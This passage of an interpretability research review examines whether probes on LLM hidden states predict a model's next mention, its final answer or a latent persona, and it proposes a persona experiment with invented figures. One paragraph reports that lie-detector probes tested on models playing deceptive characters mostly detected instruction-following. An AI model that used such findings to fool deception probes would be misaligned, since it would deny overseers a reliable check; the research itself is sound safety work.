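Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer. On a public set of logic problems, Qwen's figures were 70.5% and 16.6%, although some of those positions came after the model had named the answer.

In Qwen, accuracy for the final answer rose as the model got closer to writing it, from 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the answer, it had fallen back to 38.9%. This drop suggests that the rise did not show the model reaching a decision, because a settled decision should still be detectable just after the model writes it down.

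Han and colleagues tested whether their probe was too weak to find the final answer by adding a vector for the right answer to Qwen's hidden states. With the vector at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 31.7%. The probe can therefore detect such a signal, but the model might encode its answer along a direction the probe cannot read. The state at the last layer has to specify the next token, but the result also held at layer 20 of 32, where the probes identified the next candidate 90.6% of the time and the final answer 21.2% of the time.

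In a further, exploratory experiment, the researchers took the layer-20 state from just before the model mentioned one candidate and pasted it in just before the model mentioned another. The model then named the first candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the pasted state came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. So a state can largely control the next name without affecting the eventual choice. This is unsurprising, since the whole state before a word has to contain what the network needs to write that word, but it means a successful patch can mislead researchers who check only the next word.

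### When the final answer is easier to read

The result reversed when Han and colleagues moved to Qwen3-8B and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They drew on *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which had found that probes could often predict a model's final answer long before its reasoning ended. Like that study's probe, their new one could combine hidden states from all the reasoning so far. They tested it on 467 questions, at positions where the next option the model mentioned differed from its final answer. At layer 22, the probe beat always guessing the most common letter by 23.0 percentage points when predicting the next option and by 62.8 points when predicting the final answer.

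This final-answer signal doesn't look like an imminent word, because the probe already beat the baseline by 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option. On 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was predicting the model's choice rather than the truth. The final answer is an easier target because it stays the same throughout a reply while the next mention keeps changing, but that doesn't explain how the probe could read it so early.

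The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, and Han and colleagues do not know which difference reversed the result. They tried to vary these one at a time but could not, because the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on the puzzles. They rightly do not treat this failure as evidence that the information is missing. In an exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the results at the more reliable of two layers also favoured the final answer, so the difference between the models is probably not the whole explanation.

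A signal that predicts the model's wrong answer to an exam question is consistent with a decision or a false belief. One character can have many of either, so in both cases the probe is not detecting a persona.

### A test for a persona

Of the three explanations, only a persona predicts what the model will do on an unrelated question. A researcher can therefore test for one by training a probe on choices in one set of questions and using it, without retraining, to predict choices in another. The test must prevent the probe from succeeding just by decoding the model's next word. To look for a cautious persona, a researcher could train the probe on choices between a sure payment and a gamble, then test whether it predicts if the model will check a message before sending it. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) applies this logic to people, using language models to predict individuals' decisions. It found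 that its model's hidden states carried information about a participant's tendencies from one psychological task to another.

The second set of questions has to be one on which the personas would differ. Suppose two equally common personas choose the cautious option at rates r and 1 − r. A perfect persona probe ranks a random cautious reply above a random incautious one with probability r² and ties with probability 2r(1 − r). Counting ties as half gives

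AUROC = r² + r(1 − r) = r

If r is 0.6 on the new questions, even a perfect persona probe scores only 0.6, while a probe for the earlier decision should score 0.5. Researchers could measure r in advance by assigning each persona in a prompt. Training on several personas would also help, because Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on one persona's preferences stays biased towards those preferences.

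A probe that works across tasks has not necessarily found a persona. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to separate hidden states that help a model solve a problem from those that don't. A probe trained on one reasoning task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks. The probes detected something general, but it was progress toward a solution rather than a character trait. Using questions with no right answer would rule out that explanation. The researcher should also vary whether the cautious option is "yes" or "no", A or B, and longer or shorter.

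A probe can also learn to recognise the prompt that assigns a persona. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes for lying on models that played characters such as a flat-earther. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from a character, most of the earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, one probe's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.328 and another's from 0.862 to 0.438. Several probes seemed to have learned whether an answer followed instructions. When a model was asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, nearly all the earlier probes scored wrong answers in the requested format, such as "[11]", as more truthful than correct answers in the wrong format, such as "(13)". A persona probe should likewise be tested on different choices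 made under the same prompt.

The probe's labels should come from what the model chose rather than what the situation called for. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a probe on the state before the reply identified which of three approaches suited a person asking for advice, with a balanced accuracy of 65.4%, compared with 59.9% for a probe on the input embeddings alone. The model's replies took the suitable approach only 30.8% of the time. The state contained information about the persona that would fit, but the model usually replied with a different one.

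To control for next-word probabilities, the researcher needs to read the hidden state early enough that the next word doesn't reveal the choice. At the last token before a one-word answer, these probabilities fix the chance of each choice. A persona score cannot add any information there, even if the persona determined the probabilities, so the control would reject every persona. One way to read the state earlier is to insert the same neutral sentence into every reply, such as "Let me look at both options again", and read the state in the middle of it. Another is to follow Han and colleagues and use positions just before the model mentions the option it will reject.

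The control should also cover more than one token. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used hidden states to predict when a model would call the wrong tool. The hidden states predicted this better than the first token's probabilities did on three of four models, but no better than the probabilities of the tools' full names. A comparison with the first token alone would have made the hidden states look more informative than they were.

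Mahadik and Skapars came closest to the first half of this test, since they built directions from characters and tried them on new datasets. They also combined deceptive and flattering characters into one set of directions, which improved transfer between deception and flattery for many pairs of datasets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. But they applied their probes to replies that the model had already written. A complete test would also need to probe the states before the model reveals its choice and include the next-word control.

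## Reading hidden states across repeated samples of one prompt

To explain why a model makes different choices when given the same prompt repeatedly, researchers have to find where its replies diverge and read the hidden states there. Several studies do part of this, but nearly all use questions with right answers rather than questions about preferences. Some collect many replies to each prompt but then pool them across prompts, which obscures the differences between replies to the same prompt.

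### Finding where replies separate

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed forking-paths analysis, which needs only a model's text and token probabilities. It starts from a single reply, the base path, which the model writes by greedy decoding. At each token of that reply, the researchers list the alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, put each one in place of the original token, and let the model finish the reply 30 times. They then average the final answers, giving each alternative its own probability as a weight:

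o_t = Σ_w p(w | x_<t) · o_{t,w}

Here x_<t is the base path before token t, w is a possible next token, and o_{t,w} is the distribution of final answers after w. If the only answers are A and B, the entry for A in o_t is q, the probability of A given the prompt and the sampled prefix. Plotting o_t against t shows how likely each answer is as the reply gets longer.

A token is a forking token if replacing it with another likely token would lead to a very different distribution of final answers. The paper's threshold for "very different" was strict. In one of its main analyses, a change from 50:50 to 85:15 would not count.

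They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks with 30 questions each, using about a million tokens per base path. In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely final answer until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

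Neither fork looks like a change of character. The first is a wrong guess about a fact, and a preference for brackets is hard to connect to any persona. Researchers can use forks to decide where to look for a persona state, but most forks may have nothing to do with personas. Forks may also be rarer when there is no right answer. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one sudden shift in 63% of questions about joining the last letters of names, but in only 7% of stories where the model had to choose between two endings.

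Resampling to find forks takes a lot of compute. Checking whether several next tokens are about equally likely takes less, but it can mislead because the choice of token may change the wording without changing the answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", which lead to much the same reply.

Small samples can also make forks appear where there are none. An estimate of a probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 9 percentage points with 30 continuations and 1.6 points with 1,000. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled two 8-billion-parameter models hundreds of times at each step of their answers to exam questions. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp forks. The remaining noise shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, as expected for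 independent draws.

Both studies compare samples of one prompt, all branching from the same base reply. They can locate the points where that reply might have turned out differently, but they cannot measure how much a hundred independently sampled replies differ by their thirtieth token. Neither study reads hidden states.

### Hidden states along one reply

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, combined forking-paths analysis with steering and probing in Llama 3.2 3B. For steering, they chose four reasoning questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten trial replies. To build a steering vector for an answer, they collected 500 replies to the question that ended with that answer and 500 that ended with a different answer, then subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the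 first.

This comparison is between samples of one prompt, and the resulting vectors sorted held-out replies with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But they worked best late in the reply, at around token 200 in the main example, when the text probably already contained the answer. Such a vector may therefore represent "the answer is B" rather than whatever led the model to B.

Zur and colleagues then added the vector starting at each token of the base path in turn, drew ten continuations each time, and measured how much more often the model reached the target answer than it did without steering. In the main example, the model has to work out the profit or loss on a book. Steering towards "3% profit" was fairly successful until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, and had almost no effect afterwards. For this question, steering success across token positions correlated with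 the unsteered probability of the target answer at R = 0.57, with both on a logarithmic scale. The average R over all four questions was 0.64.

They conclude that steering works best while the model is still uncertain. But a vector that changed the log-odds by the same amount everywhere would also move a probability near 50% much further than one near zero. The correlation between uncertainty and the effect of steering therefore doesn't require a separate state in which the model's choice is already fixed.

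In the second experiment, Zur and colleagues used ten algebra questions to train linear probes that predict the whole distribution o_t from the hidden state at token t. The loss was the KL divergence between the predicted and measured distributions. At layer 8, it was 0.11 for probes on Llama's states and 0.19 for probes on the states of Gemma 2 2B, another model reading the same text. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85. Zur and colleagues suggest that Llama's states may contain information about its later choices beyond what is in the text.

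However, they tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than held-out replies. Since o_t hardly changes for long stretches between forks, a probe can do well on token 61 just because its hidden state resembles those of tokens 60 and 62. Nobody has tested whether such a probe, trained on some replies to a question, could predict the outcome of another reply to the same question. Gemma is also the smaller model, so part of its disadvantage may come from being worse at the algebra. The study used four questions for steering and ten for probing, all about reasoning, so it is best taken as a demonstration of the method.

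### Persona directions during reasoning

Unlike the vectors discussed so far, those in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) represent personas. The eight personas come from a theory of how people solve problems, and include an interpreter who restates the question, an explorer who tries out ideas, a monitor who checks progress and an arbiter who commits to an answer. The researchers built a vector for each persona from contrasting instructions. While four models answered exam questions, the researchers projected the hidden state at every token of each reply onto all eight vectors.

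On average, the interpreter direction was strongest at the start of a reply and the arbiter direction at the end. These personas are closer to stages of work than to characters with preferences, but the pattern still matters for any study of split choices, because two replies can have different persona scores at token 50 merely because one has reached a later stage.

It is also uncertain how well the directions measure what their names suggest. Another model labelled each paragraph with the persona it expressed. The hidden-state scores matched these labels better than a fixed ranking by frequency on only two of the four models. Features based on the persona directions predicted whether the answer would be right, but not clearly better than features based on random directions. Steering according to the most predictive features raised accuracy on three models but lowered it from 53.0% to 38.5%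 on the fourth. Herrmann and colleagues say that their results do not imply separate agents inside the model.

The study used greedy decoding and one reply per question, so it does not compare different replies to the same prompt. Repeating it with a hundred sampled replies per question would be straightforward and could test whether replies that end in different answers already differ along the persona directions before the answer is given.

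### What hidden states add to the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, tested how much hidden states add to information that is easier to obtain when detecting errors in answers about cybersecurity. Their baseline combined the prompt, the wording of the reply, the answer, token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. They then added a probe's score and measured the change in AUROC.

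When the models had to recall the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses, hidden states alone reached an AUROC of 0.944 for Qwen2.5 7B. Adding them to the baseline raised its AUROC only from 0.989 to 0.991, and the largest gain on this task was about 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, adding them raised the baseline's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.769 to 0.808, a gain of 0.039.

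The size of such a gain depends heavily on the baseline. When Li and colleagues left out the token probabilities and the agreement among samples, the apparent contribution of Qwen's hidden states to the multiple-choice task grew from 0.029 to 0.257. The combined predictor's AUROC fell from 0.849 to 0.825, but the baseline's fell far more. If a persona probe beats a weak text baseline by a wide margin, most of that margin could be due to the baseline's weakness.

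The study also reads the model's hidden states at the answer tokens, which is too late to explain how the model arrived at its answer. The recall task has six replies per prompt, but the AUROC pools all the replies together. For multiple choice, the researchers score only one reply per question.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for how much this pooling matters. AUROC compares pairs that consist of one right and one wrong reply. If λ is the fraction of those pairs in which both replies answer the same prompt, then

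AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

With one reply per prompt, λ is 0. In the recall task, Qwen gave 693 wrong replies, spread over 345 prompts, and 7,971 right ones, which makes about 5.5 million wrong-right pairs. Each prompt had at most six replies, so at most about 2,800 of these pairs can have both replies from the same prompt, and λ is at most 0.05%. Going from guessing to perfect discrimination within prompts would raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0003, so the recall result is almost entirely a comparison between prompts.

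### Right and wrong replies to the same question

Bulut then tested how much an early reading can reveal within one prompt, using public data with 256 replies to each of 128 maths problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the first four tokens of each reply predicted whether its answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.849 pooled across problems, close to an earlier published result. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong replies to compare, the same probe had an average AUROC of 0.496 within a problem. Within-problem prediction stayed at chance at all ten points tested, up to token 512.

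The probe had learned which problems were hard. Scoring each reply by how often the model solved that problem in its other attempts, without using the reply itself, gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

A probe trained on pooled data could miss a weaker signal within problems, so Bulut trained another after subtracting each problem's average hidden state from the hidden states of its replies. This probe was at chance at token 4 and reached 0.556 at token 32. A persona study should also subtract each prompt's average, because doing so removes whatever the prompt alone determines.

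Although the average was small, there were three problems on which failures were rare and a probe fitted to that problem alone could detect them from the first four tokens, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two of the three, the failed replies were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. This is the closest these data come to showing two ways of behaving under one prompt. The difference might come from a hasty persona and a careful one, or from a formatting habit that begins with a particular first word. Bulut obtained the hidden states by running the replies through a compressed copy of the model, and the compression may have obscured some weak signals.

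*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a more favourable result from ten samples per question. Among answers to the same question, its probe ranked right ones above wrong ones much more often than chance, though less reliably than it did across all samples. Counting how many of the ten samples gave the same answer worked about as well as the probe.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between a probe and the text. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a small model that runs its layers four times for each token, and applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of its replies to logic puzzles, excluding replies that had already stated an answer. In 73 held-out pairs of one right and one wrong reply to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right reply higher 74% of the time. A simple classifier based on the words in the same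 text did so 75% of the time.

Early hidden states can therefore differ in a useful way between samples of one prompt, at least on these puzzles. But the words differ too, and the difference could be detected without a probe. The signal seems to reflect haste. In most pairs the wrong reply stated its answer first, and the probe was right in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. The probe's accuracy was 53% on school maths problems and 57% on a sister model, with margins of error too wide to tell whether there was any signal.

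### A proposed experiment

None of these studies fully tests the persona explanation. The preference studies do not compare samples, and the studies that compare samples measure whether an answer is right. The following is a rough proposal for the missing experiment, with invented figures.

1. Choose a question without a right answer, such as whether the model would rather write a limerick (X) or sort receipts. Assign a playful and a serious persona in separate prompts, and measure how often each picks X.
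2. Remove the persona assignment, sample 200 replies, and cut each one after the same number of tokens, before it discusses either option. The prompt could ask for an opening remark about the weather, which would give a persona room to appear before the choice does.
3. Read the persona weights from the hidden state at the cut, using persona vectors from other prompts.
4. Draw 20 continuations from each prefix and record the share that pick X.
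5. From the same prefixes, draw 20 continuations in which the user interrupts with an unrelated question on which the personas differ, such as what to name a cat.

Ending every prefix with the same neutral sentence would provide the next-word control. Kirin's method for choosing where to cut the replies is also worth copying. Before looking at any outcomes, Kirin fixed a rule for detecting stated answers and chose the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training replies had not yet stated an answer. Cutting earlier is better than discarding many replies, because the replies that state an answer early may be the ones that express a particular persona.

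The experiment needs 8,000 continuations. At 100 tokens each, that is 800,000 tokens, slightly less than the forking-paths analysis of a single GPT-3.5 reply.

Researchers should also check that they can find a persona when they know it is there. They could generate openings under the playful and serious prompts, delete the persona instructions, and place each opening after the neutral prompt. If the persona weights are similar for the playful and serious openings, a negative result in the main experiment would be little evidence against a persona. If the continuations don't differ either, the openings are too short or too bland to restore the persona.

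### The expected numbers

Suppose the playful persona has a weight of 0.7 and picks X 90% of the time, and the serious persona has a weight of 0.3 and picks X 20% of the time. Overall, the model picks X with probability

p = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

and the variance of the choice is 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.214. If the prefixes fully settle which persona is speaking, this variance divides into two parts:

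- **Between prefixes:** 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.103, or 48%.
- **Within prefixes:** 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.111, or 52%.

Even in a clear persona mixture, slightly more than half of the variance in choices comes from randomness within each persona. Someone who knew the persona behind every reply could predict individual choices with an AUROC of only 0.84, because each persona sometimes picks the option it usually rejects.

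The researcher cannot observe q for a prefix directly, only the share of 20 continuations that pick X. Chance raises the variance of these shares above that of q by the average of q(1 − q)/20, which here is 0.111/20, or about 0.0055. The observed shares should therefore have a variance of about 0.108, and subtracting 0.0055 recovers q's variance of 0.103. Bigelow and colleagues found in *Forking Fast* that the noise in their resampled answers behaved like independent draws, which supports this correction. In a real experiment, the researcher would not know q but could estimate the correction by averaging s(1 − s)/19 over the prefixes, where s is each prefix's observed share.

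The correction matters most when q doesn't vary between prefixes. If q were 0.69 after every prefix, the observed shares would still have a variance of 0.214/20, or 0.011, a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Some prefixes would appear to lead to X in half of their continuations and others in nearly nine out of ten. With 200 prefixes, the corrected variance would be close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.001, so the experiment could detect differences between prefixes that account for as little as 1 or 2% of the total variance.

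A real opening would rarely determine the persona completely. Suppose it raises the weight of the playful persona to 0.9 in three quarters of the replies and lowers it to 0.1 in the rest. The average weight is still 0.7, but q is 0.83 or 0.27 instead of 0.9 or 0.2. The variance between prefixes falls to 0.059, or 27% of the total. Measuring at several cuts would show how this share changes as the reply gets longer, although it should rise under any explanation.

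The persona account makes a more specific prediction. If w is the weight of the playful persona after a prefix, then

q = 0.2 + 0.7w

The researcher already measured both constants by assigning the personas in step 1, so the account predicts a specific line in advance. A correlation alone between w and q would be weaker evidence, because many things could produce one. The prediction assumes that a persona picks X equally often whether a prompt assigns it or it emerges from sampling, and that the fitted weights behave like probabilities. The weights Yan and colleagues measured in Llama often did not, so researchers might first have to calibrate the fitted weights on the openings from known personas.

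### Three explanations and their predictions

Variation between prefixes would not establish a persona mixture, because the opening might lead the model to a decision about limericks and receipts while the persona stays the same. This is also within-persona randomness, but it enters before the cut instead of after it. The table gives the predictions for the simplest version of each explanation. It assumes that, when asked to name the cat, the playful persona picks a silly name 80% of the time and the serious one 30%, which averages to 65% across the mixture.

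| | Persona mixture | Randomness after the cut | Decision on this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of X after a prefix | 0.9 or 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.9 or 0.2 |
| Variance of the observed shares | 0.108 | 0.011 | 0.108 |
| Variance after correction | 0.103 | 0 | 0.103 |
| Do persona weights predict the share? | Yes | No | No |
| Probability of a silly cat name | 0.8 or 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The researcher can use the variance to distinguish randomness after the cut from the other two explanations. The researcher needs the persona weights and the cat to distinguish a persona from a decision.

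The result could well fall between those in the columns. If the corrected variance were 0.103 and the persona weights accounted for 0.040 of it, they would explain 19% of the total variance in the choice. The remaining 0.063 could come from decisions about the question, personas missing from the researcher's list, or errors in reading the weights. Such reading errors make the persona's share look too small, so 19% would be closer to a minimum.

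The subject of the text could also make persona weights match choices. A reply that opens with a pun may score as playful because puns resemble the text used to build the playful vector, and may then choose the limerick because verse follows naturally from wordplay. The cat's name is only a partial check, because a pun might also encourage silly names. A better set of unrelated questions would include some where the playful persona's preference has nothing to do with jokes, such as accepting a gamble or leaving a task unfinished.

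### When the text already reveals the persona

One objection is that the prefix itself could reveal the persona. If one reply opens with a joke about drizzle and another gives the humidity to one decimal place, a reader could guess from the text alone which will choose the limerick, and the hidden states would seem unnecessary.

An ordinary language model computes its hidden states from the visible tokens, so it cannot make a random choice and remember it without writing it into the text. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) describes a different kind of text generator, which updates a private memory at each step as it writes. Such a generator could randomly pick a playful or serious persona at the start, store the choice in memory, and write ten neutral sentences before the persona showed in the text.

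The paper proves that a generator without a private state can produce the same distribution of text as one with a private state. The generator estimates how probable each private state is, given the text so far, and uses those estimates to predict the next piece. With two personas, the estimates are the persona weights. After ten neutral sentences, the weights are still 0.7 and 0.3, and no probe can determine which persona the reply will express, because that is not yet settled.

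Anyone with the text and the network could recompute the hidden states, so everything a probe could read from the prefix is in principle in the text. A text baseline tests only whether another reader can extract the same information from the words. In the proposed experiment, a suitable baseline would be a different language model that reads the prompt and the prefix and is trained on the same prefixes as the probe to predict the share of continuations that pick X.

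If this baseline predicts the shares as well as the persona weights do, as the text classifier did in Kirin's puzzles, the probe would add no evidence of its own. The persona explanation could still be right, since a character that shows in its words may still drive the choice. But the explanation would then rest on the answers to unrelated questions, which researchers can collect without looking inside the model.

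If the persona weights predict better than the baseline, the model's states contain something the baseline did not capture. The states might encode a persona based on cues too subtle or peculiar for an outside reader to notice, or the baseline might be poor. The advantage over a reasonable baseline can be small. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 and the text baseline 0.78, and adding the probe's score to the baseline improved it by about 0.04.

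If the baseline predicts the choice better than the persona weights do, the text contains cues that the persona vectors do not capture, such as an early hint of a decision about the receipts. Adding the persona weights to the baseline would show whether they still improve its predictions.

A researcher could sharpen this comparison by selecting, from the 200 prefixes, pairs for which the text baseline predicts the same share of X but the persona weights differ. If the continuations differ in the direction that the weights predict, the model is responding to something in its own text that the baseline did not detect. These pairs would also be the best ones for exchanging the persona component between replies, because a change in the choice would be harder to attribute to anything an outside reader could have seen in the text.
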